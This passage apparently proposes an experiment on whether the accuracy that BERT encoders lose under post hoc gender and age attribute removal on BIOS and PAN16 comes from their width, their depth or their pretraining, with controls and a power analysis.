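Google released BERT-Mini as part of a family of encoders with 2 to 12 layers and vectors of 128 to 768 numbers, all pretrained in the same way. An experiment could use this family to test the two combinations that existing removal studies lack, a shallow wide encoder and a deep narrow one.

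1. Take encoders with 4 layers and width 256, 4 layers and width 768, 12 layers and width 256, and 12 layers and width 768. Add a fifth with 12 layers and width 768 whose pretraining stopped early, when it predicted hidden words only as well as BERT-Mini does.
2. Fine-tune each on BIOS and PAN16, with a separate search for the best learning rate. On PAN16, keep all of an author's tweets in the same split.
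3. Freeze the encoder and train gates post hoc at several removal weights, using the same number of hidden units per gate throughout.
4. Train a second set of gates on the task alone, and a third against randomly shuffled gender or age labels.
5. Train new probes and compare the encoders' accuracy losses at the same share of leakage left, measuring each loss from the gates trained on the task alone.

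If width is the cause, the deep narrow encoder should lose accuracy and the shallow wide one should not, while the reverse should happen if depth is the cause. The encoder with shortened pretraining is the same size as BERT-Base, so a loss there would suggest that the cause is what the network had learned. The shuffled labels carry no information about anyone, so any accuracy lost with them comes from training against an adversary rather than from entanglement.

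Three runs per condition would be too few. If accuracy varies between runs with a standard deviation of 0.4 points, as ConGater's did with BERT-Mini on BIOS, the difference in the accuracy that two encoders lose to removal has a standard error of 0.46 points with three runs and 0.25 with ten. A study with ten runs could therefore detect a difference of the size reported on PAN16, but a difference of half a point would still be borderline.
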